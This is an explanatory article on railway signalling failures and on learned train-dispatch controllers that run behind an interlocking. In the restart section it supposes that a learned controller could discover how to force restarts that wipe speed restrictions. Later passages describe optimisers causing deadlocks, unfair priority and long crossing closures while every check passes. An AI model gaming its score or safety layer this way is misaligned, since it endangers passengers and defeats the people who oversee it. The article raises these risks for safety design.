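Railway Gazette notes that the official report lacks some technical details, and it is unclear whether anyone had formally verified the LKD2-T1. A proof that "a green signal implies a clear section" would miss this fault if it assumed that train detection is always correct, as the junction model at P does. To catch the fault, the model would need separate variables for whether a train is present and whether one is detected, and a step in which detection stops updating. An engineer could also have tested for the fault by removing the fuse while a train stood in the section and checking the signal.

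### When missing data counts as permission

In each of the three cases, equipment lost information and carried on as if the missing information were harmless:

| Case | What was missing | How the equipment treated the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian Coast | Speed restrictions | No restriction applies |
| Hong Kong | The conflict zone at the crossover | The routes do not conflict |
| Wenzhou | Up-to-date track detection | The section is still clear |

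The restart in Wales shows that losing a prohibition has a different effect from losing a permission. Movement authorities give trains permission to proceed, so trains had to wait when the radio block centre stopped issuing them. But when the centre lost its speed restrictions, which are prohibitions, trains could go faster because the missing restrictions were no longer enforced.

Engineers can often replace a prohibition with a required permission, so that missing data keeps trains slow. After a restart, the radio block centre could impose 30 km/h everywhere until it received a complete list of restrictions, and it could require an explicit message even if the list was empty. Trains would be delayed whenever that message was late.

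Old data needs similar treatment. At junction P, for instance, the interlocking could treat section J as occupied if the last report from track detection was more than two seconds old. The time stamp has to come from the original source and travel with the data. In Wales, the messages sent every half second were always fresh, but they only confirmed that the connections worked, while the restrictions on the screen dated from before the restart.

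Standby computers pose a harder problem, because both copying data to them and leaving it out can be dangerous. The GEST servers synchronised their databases every five seconds. While trying to restore the service, a technician cleared server 2's database and later reconnected that server to server 1. When server 2 restarted, it showed the same "unknown exception" error that engineers later produced with a corrupted database, so it had probably copied the bad record. The Hong Kong design avoided copying bad data in this way, but it left standby computer C without data it needed.

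A standby computer can reduce both risks if it rebuilds its data from the track and compares the result with an approved list of what must be there. If the two disagree, it should not take control. This makes the railway less reliable, which partly defeats the purpose of a standby, but an interlocking has a safe state it can enter.

### Restarts belong in the proof

In both Wales and Hong Kong, the system correctly entered a safe state, but became dangerous when it left that state with incomplete data. An induction proof can miss this because it begins from a starting state that engineers tend to think occurs only once, on an empty railway.

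Suppose the interlocking at the junction restarts with a main-line train in J. Its memory returns to the starting values, in which P is unlocked, so a request for R2 moves P under the train. The earlier proof does not cover this, because the table of steps has no row for a restart. The engineer has to add one:

| Step | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking restarts | Always | Both signals turn red, and P locks in its present position |

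The invariants still hold with this row. The restart doesn't move P, so P is still set correctly for any train in J. P is locked, as the invariant for an occupied J requires, and no signal is green. P can unlock only once J is clear. If the restart unlocked P instead, the proof would fail at this row and reveal the mistake.

The same applies to a takeover by a standby computer, a stopped thread or a frozen input. Engineers should add each as a step that can happen at any moment. They will still miss failures they have not thought of, but restarts, takeovers and frozen inputs are predictable enough to include every time.

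### A learned controller may cause more restarts

The restart in Wales began with an unusual request, which RAIB describes as a situation the programmers had not foreseen. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. A learned controller that sends odd sequences of requests might trigger them far more often. If restarts happened once an hour instead of once a month, a fault that appears only after a restart would have about 730 times as many chances to cause harm.

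The controller might even learn to trigger restarts. Suppose each of the seven restrictions were 500 m long and cut the speed from 80 to 30 km/h. Losing all seven would save each train more than four minutes, ignoring the time spent braking and accelerating. If the training simulator reproduced the fault and scored only delay, a controller that found a way to force a restart would earn a better score, because hours of faster running would follow a short interruption. It could learn to do this without any representation of speed restrictions. If the simulator left the fault out, the controller could not learn to exploit it, and the engineers would not discover it in training.

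As a precaution, the safety layer could lock out the controller after an unplanned restart and accept requests only from a person until staff had found the cause. Engineers should also treat restarts as warnings, even when each one ends safely. In Wales, radio block centre failures that affected trains were more than three times as frequent as the reliability target allowed, and RAIB criticised the frequent restarts because they made safety depend so heavily on the signallers' check.

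Shields that adapt to measurements can lose more information in a restart than a fixed interlocking can. The shield of Feng and colleagues, for example, has to store both its braking estimate and how much of its safety budget it has used. If a restart returns the estimate to its cautious starting figure but the shield loses its record of the budget used, it can use the whole budget again. Three such restarts in one journey could make the permitted probability of error four times what the designer intended. After a restart, the shield should therefore discard its braking estimate, which may no longer suit the rails, but keep its record of the budget used. If that record is lost, it should treat the budget as used up.

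### Checking the layer before the controller returns

After the incident in Wales, staff at first entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train to confirm that it received them. They later used a separate data logger instead of the test train, and also checked daily what the system was transmitting. These methods test the information that reaches the trains, which staff could not do from the GEST screen.

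A similar test could check the interlocking under a learned controller. While the trains are stopped and the controller is disconnected, a separate program requests two conflicting routes, R1 and then R2. If the interlocking grants both, the controller stays disconnected. In Hong Kong, such a test on the crossover at Central would have exposed the missing conflict zone before any train moved.

A large station with 190 routes has 17,955 pairs of routes, which would take about five hours to test at one pair per second. It would be quicker to compare the exclusions in the interlocking's memory with an approved copy and test only a sample of pairs with real requests. The comparison program must read the memory the interlocking is actually using. Reading a copy on the server that loaded the data would repeat the mistake made with GEST.

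Such checks matter more once software replaces the staff. In Wales, a driver finally raised the alarm. British drivers must read a weekly notice of temporary restrictions, which gave them information independent of GEST, though three of the four drivers that morning reported nothing. On a driverless train, a small program could hold the same notice and compare it with what the radio block centre sends. The notice would have to reach the program without passing through the radio block centre or GEST, and this would need to be a written requirement.

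## What went wrong when the safety system was misinformed or bypassed?

An interlocking with a correct program and correct data can still let two trains collide, because it handles only reports about the railway. For the junction at P, the proof establishes something like this:

> S1 is green only if the detection equipment reports J clear and P in the main-line position.

Passengers' safety also depends on four assumptions in the proof: the report about J is true, the report about P is true, a braking train stops within the expected distance, and nobody sends a train past S1 while it is red. Investigators have traced fatal accidents to the failure of each assumption.

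### A stopped train that read as clear track

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

The metro's track circuits were an electronic version of the relay circuit described earlier. A transmitter sent a signal into the rails of each section, and the section read as vacant only if a receiver detected the signal. The design relied on the rails being the signal's only path to the receiver.

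The equipment in track circuit B2-304 had a fault called parasitic oscillation, in which an electronic circuit generates an unwanted signal of its own. Railway Age's *Metrorail signal failure prompts NTSB safety recommendations* explains that this signal resembled the real one and reached the receiver without passing through the rails, so a train's axles could not short it out. When train 214 stopped in the section, the receiver still picked up a signal and the section read as vacant.

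Because of that report, the automatic train control treated the section as empty. It stopped sending speed commands to train 214 and did not hold back train 112, which was following it. According to an NTSB letter of recommendations, the system should have sent train 214 a speed suited to the train ahead of it, and train 112 a speed that kept it clear of train 214.

The fault had become dangerous five days earlier, on 17 June, when a crew replaced an impedance bond, the component that connects the circuit to the rails, and increased the transmitter's power to suit the new one. The investigators' findings, reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, state that the new power level was within the equipment's design limits and would have been harmless without the oscillation. After the work, the circuit wrongly read as vacant, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash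 Was Failure*, but train operators reported nothing. A moving train would soon have reached the next section, where working equipment could detect it, and operators were used to changes in their speed commands.

Crews can test a track circuit by laying a metal strap across the rails in place of an axle. The metro's procedures required this test at set positions along the section, and the investigators concluded that the crew had not used the proper positions.

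There had also been a warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains, a wrong-side failure that nearly caused a collision. The metro wrote a more thorough test in response, but none of the technicians NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew of it. NTSB also found the same oscillation in the Rosslyn equipment, and archived data showed that the circuit there had been malfunctioning since at least 1988.

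Software could detect many such failures by checking the order of events. A train cannot leave a section without entering a neighbouring one, so a simple rule would be:

> A section that held a train may read as clear only after a neighbouring section has read as occupied.

If train 214 disappeared from one section without appearing in the next, the system would keep treating the first as occupied. Interlockings already use a similar rule when they release a route section by section. However, a brief fault in a working circuit could leave a nonexistent train on the display, and staff would have to confirm that the track was empty before clearing it from the display.

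### A wire too many

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train hit the back of another that had stopped at Clapham Junction in south London, and an empty train then ran into the wreckage. Thirty-five people died. The public inquiry under Anthony Hidden traced the collision to a single old wire that had created an unwanted electrical path.

A relay could hold a signal at a proceed aspect only while it received current, which was supposed to pass through a contact that opened when a train occupied the track ahead. While engineers were renewing the signalling, a technician installed new wiring in the relay room and disconnected the old wire at one end, but left the other end connected to the supply. The technician did not cut back the bare loose end or tie it away. About two weeks later, on the day before the accident, other work in the room pushed the wire against its former terminal. Current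 could now reach the relay without passing through the contact, so the signal did not turn red for a train standing beyond it.

Engineers call this a false feed. In a fail-safe circuit, current indicates that it is safe to proceed, so a missing wire stops trains, but an extra wire that supplies current can let them proceed when it is unsafe. At Fort Totten, too, the equipment received a signal by a route its designers had not intended.

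An independent inspector could have found the extra wire by counting the wires on each terminal and checking them against the diagram, but nobody did. The technician had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks. After the inquiry, British railways introduced limits on working hours and much stricter rules for testing new wiring.

In August 2017 a passenger train leaving London Waterloo struck a stationary engineering train at low speed because the points ahead were in the wrong position. During rebuilding work, somebody had added temporary wiring that was not in the approved design, and it made the interlocking register the points as correctly set. Nobody was hurt. Britain's rail accident investigator warned that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

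### The crossover at Balasore

The worst recent accident of this kind happened on 2 June 2023 at Bahanaga Bazar station, in India's Balasore district. It killed 295 people and gravely injured 176, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, Rajya Sabha's *Inquiry report on Balasore train accident* (2023).

A goods train loaded with iron ore had been waiting on a loop line since about 18:34. At 18:52 the signals cleared for the Coromandel Express to run straight through on the main line. The express approached at 128 km/h with a green signal, but crossover 17A/B, a linked pair of points, was set for the loop. The express turned onto the loop and hit the goods train. Derailed coaches from the express then struck the last two coaches of a third train.

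The station's electronic interlocking would normally have prevented a green signal while the crossover was set for the loop. But according to the inspection described in Outlook India's *Preliminary joint inspection report from Balasore reveals details of Odisha train accident*, the panel showed the points set for the main line when the points on the track were set for the loop. The interlocking therefore applied its rules to false information.

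The false report came from altered wiring in a trackside hut. The Commission of Railway Safety (2026), which investigates Indian rail accidents, blames two pieces of work: an earlier change to the signalling circuits in the hut, and the replacement of a level-crossing barrier that was under way that day. A passage of the inquiry report quoted by Indus Valley Times refers to a false feed into the interlocking's logic for the crossover. The effect would have been as follows:

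| Actual position of the crossover | Report with correct wiring | Report with the false feed |
|---|---|---|
| Main line | Main line | Main line |
| Loop | Loop | Main line |

The reported position was correct as long as the crossover lay towards the main line, so a test that checked only this position would pass. A proper test moves the points both ways while somebody at the track compares their actual position with the one shown on the panel.

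Investigators believe the crew did not have the right circuit diagram. ThePrint reports that nobody had supplied an approved one specific to the station. India's Central Bureau of Investigation alleged in court that the crew had used a diagram for a different level crossing, according to Deccan Herald's *Balasore train tragedy*.

There were warnings before the Balasore accident too. The crossover had repeatedly behaved oddly, and the inquiry concluded that signalling staff could have traced the false feed if the station master had reported this to them. A similar incident had occurred on 16 May 2022, and Frontline quotes the inquiry's view that the accident would not have happened if the railway had dealt with wrong wiring then.

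The Commission of Railway Safety's most useful technical recommendation is a consistency check. Points have one relay that picks up when they lie in the normal position and another that picks up when they lie in the reverse position. They can't lie both ways, so if both relays pick up, there is a fault. The Commission proposed that the interlocking should then block every signal over those points and shut down. Indian Railways revised its standard circuit in August 2024 in response. Indian Railways rejected a second proposal, to suppress the command to move points that already read as normal, because that would have caused other problems.

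The check detects a false feed to the "normal" relay only if the "reverse" relay still works. If the same wiring error also disconnects the "reverse" relay, the interlocking receives one consistent, wrong report. Separate cables for each relay would make this less likely. The Commission also recommended removing intermediate relays and connecting the equipment directly to the interlocking by optical fibre, which Indian Railways is trying out.

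Detection of the points' position can also be wrong without any wiring error. At Kavaraipettai, near Chennai, saboteurs removed fittings from a set of points in October 2024 and moved one of the rails. An earlier train had passed normally at about 20:26. About five minutes later, an express approached at about 90 km/h under proceed signals, veered onto the loop and hit a row of empty wagons. Since the signals still showed proceed, the detection equipment evidently had not registered that the rail had moved.

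### Full braking on slippery rails

On 21 October 2024, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single line near Talerddig in Wales, although track detection and the points were both working. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured. This was the same Cambrian line that had lost its speed restrictions in 2017, and both trains had automatic train protection. RAIB's final report, *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), describes a system that issued the correct command at each step but could not achieve the intended result.

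A westbound train was due to wait in a passing loop while an eastbound one went by. Its movement authority ended at a marker in the loop:

| Distance from the marker | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 m before | The driver shuts off power | 125 km/h |
| 730 m before | The driver selects the second of three brake steps | 94 km/h |
| 640 m before | Train protection applies full braking | 91 km/h |
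| 500 m before | Train protection demands the emergency brake | 80 km/h |
| 0 m | The train passes the marker with its wheels sliding | 54 km/h |
| 1,080 m after | The trains collide | 39 km/h |

Full braking slows this type of train at about 0.88 m/s² on level track with good grip. At that rate, the train would have needed about 360 m to stop from 91 km/h, and it had 640 m. In the loop it slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s², so it would have needed 820 to 1,100 m. Beyond the loop the line descends at 1 in 56 and the rails were even more slippery, so the brakes could do little more than offset gravity.

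The emergency brake made no difference because on these trains it provides the same force as full service braking. More force would not have helped anyway, since the wheels were already sliding.

### How an assumption passed from one document to another

RAIB estimates that the coefficient of friction before the marker was about 0.06. The industry's own manual classes values from 0.05 to 0.09 as low, and describes them as typical of autumn mornings. So conditions before the marker were bad but not unusual for October. Several documents had nevertheless left them out:

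- The braking figures for the signalling system assumed "normal" adhesion, which the standards of the time did not define.
- The standard on overruns excluded those caused by low adhesion, because sanding and other measures were supposed to deal with them.
- The railway obtained permission to keep only 81 m clear beyond the marker instead of the usual 180 m, on the grounds that train protection would prevent longer overruns.
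- A seven-page risk assessment for the whole line relied on a maximum rate of 2×10⁻⁹ overruns or overspeeds per hour for each train. It did not examine individual places, so nobody considered the combination of slippery rails, a steep descent and a single line at Talerddig.

The last figure matches the sum of UNISIG's two allowances for dangerous failures of train protection equipment. But the equipment at Talerddig detected the excess speed and commanded braking, so the accident would not count against either allowance. The risk assessment had used a limit on equipment failures as a limit on overruns.

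A full overlap of 180 m would not have been enough either. The train passed the marker at 54 km/h, and even at the upper end of its measured braking rate it would have needed about 290 m more to stop. RAIB suggests that a detailed assessment might have led to a longer overlap or a lower approach speed. It classes the mismatch between the signalling and the trains as only a "possible" underlying factor, but none of the organisations involved had recognised how much safety at Talerddig depended on the train's sanders.

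Sanders drop sand in front of the wheels to restore grip. The automatic sanders did not work that evening, probably because of an electrical fault. Staff had tested them twice the day before by pressing a button, and sand came out both times. But the button had its own power supply and bypassed the relay that later proved faulty. Like the GEST screen in 2017, the test used a different path from the one the safety function relied on. The last examination that could have found the fault was nine days before the accident. RAIB's simulations indicate that working sanders would have prevented the collision, even if they had delivered less sand than they should.

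The train also had an emergency sander, which the driver could activate by striking a plunger. It was working, but the driver did not think to use it. According to the simulations, using it as soon as it became available would have stopped the train just beyond the marker. The driver expected the grip to improve, as it had before, and then concentrated on a call to the signaller. A learned controller might activate the emergency sander every time, but only if its training had included failed sanders and rails this slippery.

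The European system can make train protection more cautious in such conditions. The trackside equipment can transmit a different adhesion factor, and the train then assumes weaker brakes in its calculations. In 2011 the British transport ministry excused the Cambrian line from this requirement, noting only that the line did not need the function. This adhesion setting would be a natural place to connect a shield that adapts to measurements, as long as the shield kept a cautious limit where nobody had measured the rails.

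Leaves can also defeat two layers at once, because they can make rails slippery and can insulate a train's wheels from the rails so that track circuits fail to detect it. ORR (2024), the British rail regulator, describes a Network Rail standard that covers sites at high risk of either problem. A new draft treats the two as separate categories. Where both occur together, an interlocking could clear a signal towards a train it cannot detect, and train protection could then fail to stop the approaching train in time. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk of both failing in these conditions.

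A similar collision happened at Salisbury in October 2021, before the one at Talerddig. A train whose sanding equipment worked as designed still slid past a red signal and hit another train. The railway had cancelled that day's run of the rail-cleaning train, according to RAIL's *How the Mid Wales train collision has all the hallmarks* (2024).

### The substitute signal at Bad Aibling

An interlocking protects trains by blocking requests, and staff sometimes have to override it. On 9 February 2016 a dispatcher in Bavaria overrode one by mistake, and two regional trains collided on the single line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. The official report, *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, 2018), records 11 dead and 27 seriously injured.

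The sequence was short:

1. The dispatcher set a normal route for train 79506 from Kolbermoor towards Bad Aibling. The interlocking reserved the single line for that direction.
2. The dispatcher then tried to send train 79505 the other way. The interlocking kept its signal at red, as it should have.
3. The dispatcher gave train 79505 a substitute signal, known in Germany as Zs 1. It consists of white lights and authorises a driver to pass a signal that is red or out of order.
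4. Both trains entered the single line. The dispatcher noticed the mistake and made an emergency radio call, but it did not reach the drivers in time.

The interlocking had detected the conflict and prevented the route from being set. The substitute signal then bypassed that protection, because it is designed to let trains move when the interlocking cannot confirm that a route is safe. Train protection did not stop train 79505, since its driver had permission to pass the signal.

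Railways have substitute signals because a track circuit that fails safely would otherwise block a line until somebody repaired it. German dispatchers use them to control trains when the signalling equipment fails, according to a Bundestag document. A right-side failure therefore doesn't always end the danger, because once the trains have stopped, people have to move them without the protection that stopped them.

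Investigators found that the dispatcher had been playing an online game on duty, but they did not blame the collision on distraction alone. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung lists as contributing factors incomplete feedback from the interlocking, rules that were hard to apply and inadequate local instructions. The way the dispatcher operated the emergency call equipment also contributed.

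A red signal can mean that another train has the line or that a track circuit is broken, and a dispatcher who sees only the refusal may guess wrong. In step 2, the reason was in the interlocking's own memory, because it had just reserved the line for the opposing train. A substitute signal could therefore have one condition that does not depend on any sensor:

> Do not allow a substitute signal onto a single line while the interlocking holds a route for a train in the opposite direction.

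This would still let staff move trains past a broken track circuit. Cases where the interlocking's record of the route was wrong would need a separate, slower procedure. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, insists that railways must not weaken the principle that safety comes before smooth operation.

If engineers added a row for the substitute signal to the proof for the junction at P, the proof would show that a main-line train could enter J while P was set for the branch, violating the "no derailment" invariant. Most proofs leave this row out because they assume that trains obey signals, but the driver at Bad Aibling did obey them.

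### Three hours without signals at Rangapani

Degraded working is harder when many signals fail together. Automatic signals failed between Rangapani and Chatterhat in eastern India at 5:52 am on 17 June 2024, and staff kept the trains running by giving drivers written permission to pass them.

The Kanchanjunga Express left Rangapani at 8:33 and stopped at each signal, as its driver understood the rules to require. A container train followed at 8:44 with the same form of permission, but it travelled at 78 km/h. Its driver braked after seeing the express, but the train still hit it at about 40 km/h.

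The Commission of Railway Safety found that the station had issued form T/A 912 instead of T/D 912, the form for a failure of all signals. Staff had also failed to issue a required caution order, and the crew of the container train had no walkie-talkies. The Commission concluded that drivers and station masters understood the rules differently because they had been poorly instructed. Two months later the Railway Board replaced the regional rules for such failures with a single version.

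The Commission recommended that Indian Railways explore AI that recognises red signals and warns the driver on lines without automatic train protection. Such a warning could help a driver who has missed a signal, but it would have done little at Rangapani. The driver of the container train already had written permission to pass the signals, and the danger came from the train's speed and the other train ahead.

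If signalling equipment fails and a learned controller has never trained without signals, the safest arrangement is for it to hand over to staff, but those staff may have had little recent practice. The emergency sander at Talerddig shows how easily people forget equipment they never use. The railway would therefore need to schedule regular exercises in manual working, even though they take time.

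### How often do such failures happen?

These accidents show how protection fails but not how often. To calculate a rate, a railway has to count the wrong-side failures that hurt nobody, record the cause of each, and compare their number with the distance its trains have run. Some published figures provide part of this information.

India reported 208 cases of trains passing signals at danger between April 2019 and March 2024. Twelve, or roughly one in 17, led to collisions. The rest ended harmlessly for reasons such as a clear track ahead. Such incidents are mostly driving errors rather than interlocking failures, and automatic train protection is meant to prevent them.

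Where train protection exists, drivers may rely on it often. One Cambrian line train recorded 17 automatic brake interventions in the 21 days before the Talerddig collision. The operator had not realised they were so frequent because it lacked the software to read the relevant recorder. Most such interventions correct slight speeding and do not prevent an accident. But at that rate one train would have about 300 a year, so an estimate based on interventions being rare would be badly wrong.

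Fatal collisions between trains are extremely rare in Britain. The Newswav report *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* calls Talerddig the first fatal crash involving more than one train in over 25 years. That leaves out Great Heck in 2001, where a passenger train hit a road vehicle, derailed and then collided with a freight train, killing ten people. British passenger trains run roughly 500 million km a year, so two fatal collisions in 25 years would be about one per 6 billion km, or one per 12 billion km without Great Heck. With so few events, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

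For comparison, a train that averages 60 km/h and has 2×10⁻⁹ dangerous equipment failures per hour would suffer one every 30 billion km. Most British trains don't use the European system, so this comparison doesn't test it directly. But it suggests that causes outside the equipment budget, such as slippery rails and obstructions, can easily outweigh dangerous equipment failures.

It would be especially useful to know what share of wrong-side failures comes from faulty interlocking logic rather than from equipment, installation or people. In the accidents at Clapham, Balasore and Bad Aibling, the logic was correct, but it received false information or somebody bypassed it. That pattern is suggestive, but a collection of well-known accidents cannot establish the proportions. Even if a random sample of a dozen accidents included none caused by faulty logic, the true share could be as high as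 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

These accidents are not a random sample. Investigators write long reports about accidents that kill people, and far fewer about a faulty track circuit that a technician replaces the next morning. Railways also check carefully for logic errors before a system enters service. SafeCap, for example, found errors in the data for British interlockings while engineers could still correct them. If few accidents come from faulty logic, that may be partly because engineers check logic more thoroughly than wiring, and a railway that relaxed those checks could have more such accidents.

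Many failures are never recorded. The Rosslyn circuit malfunctioned for 17 years, the station master at Bahanaga Bazar did not report the crossover's odd behaviour, and three of the four drivers on the Cambrian line in 2017 noticed nothing worth reporting. Counts that rely on people to report faults will therefore be too low, by an unknown amount. A program could help by comparing independent records to find trains that disappear from track detection, points whose two relays disagree, and trains that brake less than their brakes should allow.

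The records also come almost entirely from railways where people or fixed programs make the requests. They show which faults those railways encountered, and how often, under ordinary timetables. A learned controller that used different tracks, ran trains closer together or braked later would encounter the same faults at different rates, and the historical figures would not show how different.

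## What harm can an optimiser do while every check passes?

Learned controllers for train traffic exist, mainly in simulators. They do the work of a dispatcher, who decides which train goes first at a junction, which track each train takes and where it waits. Their designers reward them for getting trains to their destinations and rely on another system to prevent collisions. Whether that is safe depends on what the other system checks and what the controller can do without failing a check.

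### What learned dispatchers can do

Much of the research uses Flatland, a simulated railway on a grid where trains move from cell to cell and compete for the same track. In *Flatland-RL*, Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent (2020) simplified the physics so that researchers could test new methods quickly.

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) divides the dispatcher's job between two neural networks. One decides when each train departs. The other decides at each set of points whether the train follows its planned path, takes another or stops. The paper separates these tasks because a train departs only once but requires many decisions on the way, so a single network would get little training on departures.

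The learned method was tested on maps with 7 to 80 trains, 50 times at each level. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations. At most 5% became deadlocked, meaning that they could not move for the rest of the run, and many of the others that didn't arrive never set off. On the two easiest levels, a planner from operations research, the mathematical study of scheduling and similar problems, got the most trains to their destinations. The learned method did better in heavy traffic, but the test conditions put the older methods at a disadvantage. All trains ran at the same speed, which raised the peak number of active trains from about 46 to 64, and the older methods were designed for mixed speeds.

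Castagna and colleagues did not compare their method with human dispatchers or model an interlocking. The simulator tracks which cells are occupied, and they explicitly leave safety issues aside.

Deutsche Bahn and the AI company InstaDeep used a much more realistic simulator of the network around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 343 km of track. Schneider, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller there for 13 million steps of 20 seconds, or about eight years of simulated traffic, in 72 hours. They report these shares of completed train runs:

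| Test | Learned controller | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| One busy station, 10 trains | 100% | 69% |
| Whole network, 17 to 41 trains | 94% | 14% |
| Whole network with a disrupted track | 94% | 16% |

The simple rule ran every train at full speed and chose at random between possible routes, so it was a weak baseline. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) adds a comparison with conventional optimisation, but only on computing time. The learned controller produced schedules in under 30 seconds, while conventional methods needed over an hour for 35 trains. This does not show which schedules were better.

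Here the designers did plan for an interlocking. Schneider and colleagues write that a separate protection system, not their controller, is responsible for preventing collisions. The controller only has to learn the protection system's rules well enough to send commands that the system will accept. The simulator has a replaceable module for this safety logic.

### What runs in real control rooms

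German dispatchers today use a different kind of assistant, ADA-PMB, which DB InfraGO, the operator of Germany's main rail network, has tested since 2020. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) explains why machine learning is not at its centre. It is hard to explain a learned system's choices or prove that they are the best available, and DB InfraGO must be able to justify each choice because it has to treat competing train companies equally. The program therefore solves a mathematical model of the traffic and uses machine learning only to suggest where the solver should look first.

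Each recommendation goes to a dispatcher and then to a signaller, and either can reject it. Richta (2025), in *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)*, counted recommendations around Frankfurt about which train should go first where lines join. Staff followed 7,183 and did not follow 3,048, an acceptance rate of 70%. Trains that ran as recommended gained about 100 seconds on average. This is the nearest thing to a comparison with human dispatchers, but it is weak because staff chose which recommendations to follow and may have picked the most obviously good ones.

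DB InfraGO plans to roll out AI-based dispatching gradually, with benefits from 2027. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* describes the program as purely advisory. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) reports demonstrations of similar tools for traffic controllers in Sweden in May 2026.

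Some researchers are preparing for more automation. Castagna and colleagues' work was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Another paper from the project, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), describes two arrangements that railway operators are exploring. In one, staff and the AI work out each decision together. In the other, the AI detects problems, decides what to do and does it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as train priorities. Under the second arrangement, nobody would check a request before it reached the interlocking.

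### The argument for containment

The case for allowing this has four premises:

1. The interlocking's rules cover every harm that matters.
2. The rules hold for every possible sequence of requests.
3. The assumptions behind the rules stay true when the new controller takes over.
4. The controller can affect the railway only through requests that the interlocking checks.

If all four premises are true, it doesn't matter what the controller has learned. An induction proof like the one for the junction at P strongly supports the premise about request sequences, because it covers strange sequences as well as ordinary ones. But the proof applies only while the interlocking is working, and it doesn't support the other three premises.

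### Harms that no rule forbids

Deadlock is the clearest example of a harm that an interlocking permits. Suppose a single track connects stations A and B, and each station has two platforms. A train may enter the single track only if a platform is free for it at the other end. The following can then happen:

1. Two eastbound trains arrive at A and take both platforms.
2. A westbound train arrives at B and takes one platform.
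3. A second westbound train arrives at B and takes the other.

Every train entered an empty platform over a correctly locked route. Now the eastbound trains need a platform at B, the westbound trains need one at A, and all four platforms are full. Nothing can move until somebody backs a train out. The interlocking has worked correctly, since all trains are stopped and none can collide.

The mistake was admitting the fourth train. A simple rule would prevent this by allowing trains that still have to cross the single track to occupy at most three of the four platforms. One platform then stays free for a crossing, as long as trains that have already crossed can leave. Under this rule, a train sometimes has to wait outside a station that has an empty platform. For a whole network, the rule would require that every train still has some way to reach its destination, but checking this runs into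 state explosion.

Castagna and colleagues kept deadlocks rare mainly by holding trains back. A train that never sets off cannot block another, but it also doesn't transport its passengers. Trains were in effect cancelled when they waited until too little time remained for the journey, although the team had not programmed cancellation as a choice.

Other harms depend on how the designers add up the score. ADA-PMB minimises the total delay at passenger stops, weighted by train priority. Suppose an optimiser with this kind of score holds one train for 100 minutes, which saves 60 others of equal priority two minutes each. The total delay falls by 20 minutes, but the passengers on the first train may be stuck between stations on a hot day, and some may force the doors and walk along the track. A dispatcher would probably reject that recommendation, but a fully automatic system has no dispatcher.

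Schneider and colleagues give their controller one point for each stop that a train reaches and one for its final destination. A local train with nine stops can therefore earn ten points, and a non-stop freight train only one. If training maximises the total over all trains, the controller may learn to favour the local train wherever the two compete for track. No interlocking would prevent this, but the freight company might object. Zieger and Richta wanted to avoid this kind of unequal treatment.

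Level crossings raise a similar problem. An interlocking can make sure that the barriers are down before a train arrives, but it may have no rule about how long they stay down. Suppose the barriers close for 90 seconds for each train, and 20 trains an hour use the line in both directions together:

| Spacing of trains | Total closure per hour | Longest single closure |
|---|---|---|
| One every 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 seconds |
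| Two groups of ten, 90 seconds apart | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

An optimiser might form such groups because they suit a busy station further along the line. An ambulance could then wait a quarter of an hour, and impatient pedestrians might climb over the barriers.

Wear takes longer to show. P moves for every train if trains from the main line and the branch alternate at the junction, but half as often if they pass in pairs. At 20 trains an hour for 18 hours, that is 360 movements a day compared with 180. An optimiser that gained a few seconds by alternating the trains would wear out the motor in half the time the maintenance planners expected. Worn points usually fail safely, with signals at red, but staff then have to move trains without the interlocking's protection, as the dispatcher at Bad Aibling could.

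### Why more rules are only part of the answer

Engineers can write rules for all of these harms once they have thought of them. But an interlocking works by refusing requests, so it cannot enforce a rule that requires something to happen. For example, it can stop an eleventh train from joining a group that has kept a crossing closed, but it cannot move a train that has stopped on the crossing.

Rules about waiting also weaken the idea of a safe state. If an interlocking only has to prevent collisions and derailments, it can satisfy all its rules by stopping every train. If it must also keep trains from standing between stations for more than 30 minutes, stopping every train will eventually break that rule. The waiting rule can then conflict with the rules against collisions and derailments, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.

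A railway could keep the interlocking's rules as they are and put limits on waiting in a separate program. That program would time the wait at each crossing and for each stationary train, and would call a person before a wait reached its limit. It would not need to be nearly as dependable as the interlocking, because its failure alone would not let trains collide. The railway would still need staff who could take over at short notice.

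Designers can also include these harms in the score. This is easier and lets the optimiser balance them against delay, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on any of them. Castagna and colleagues plan to optimise for several objectives at once, including delay as well as arrivals. A controller trained this way may still keep a crossing closed for 15 minutes if that improves train performance enough.

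### A controller that depends on its safety layer

Engineers can train a controller with the safety layer in place or add the layer afterwards. Both choices cause problems.

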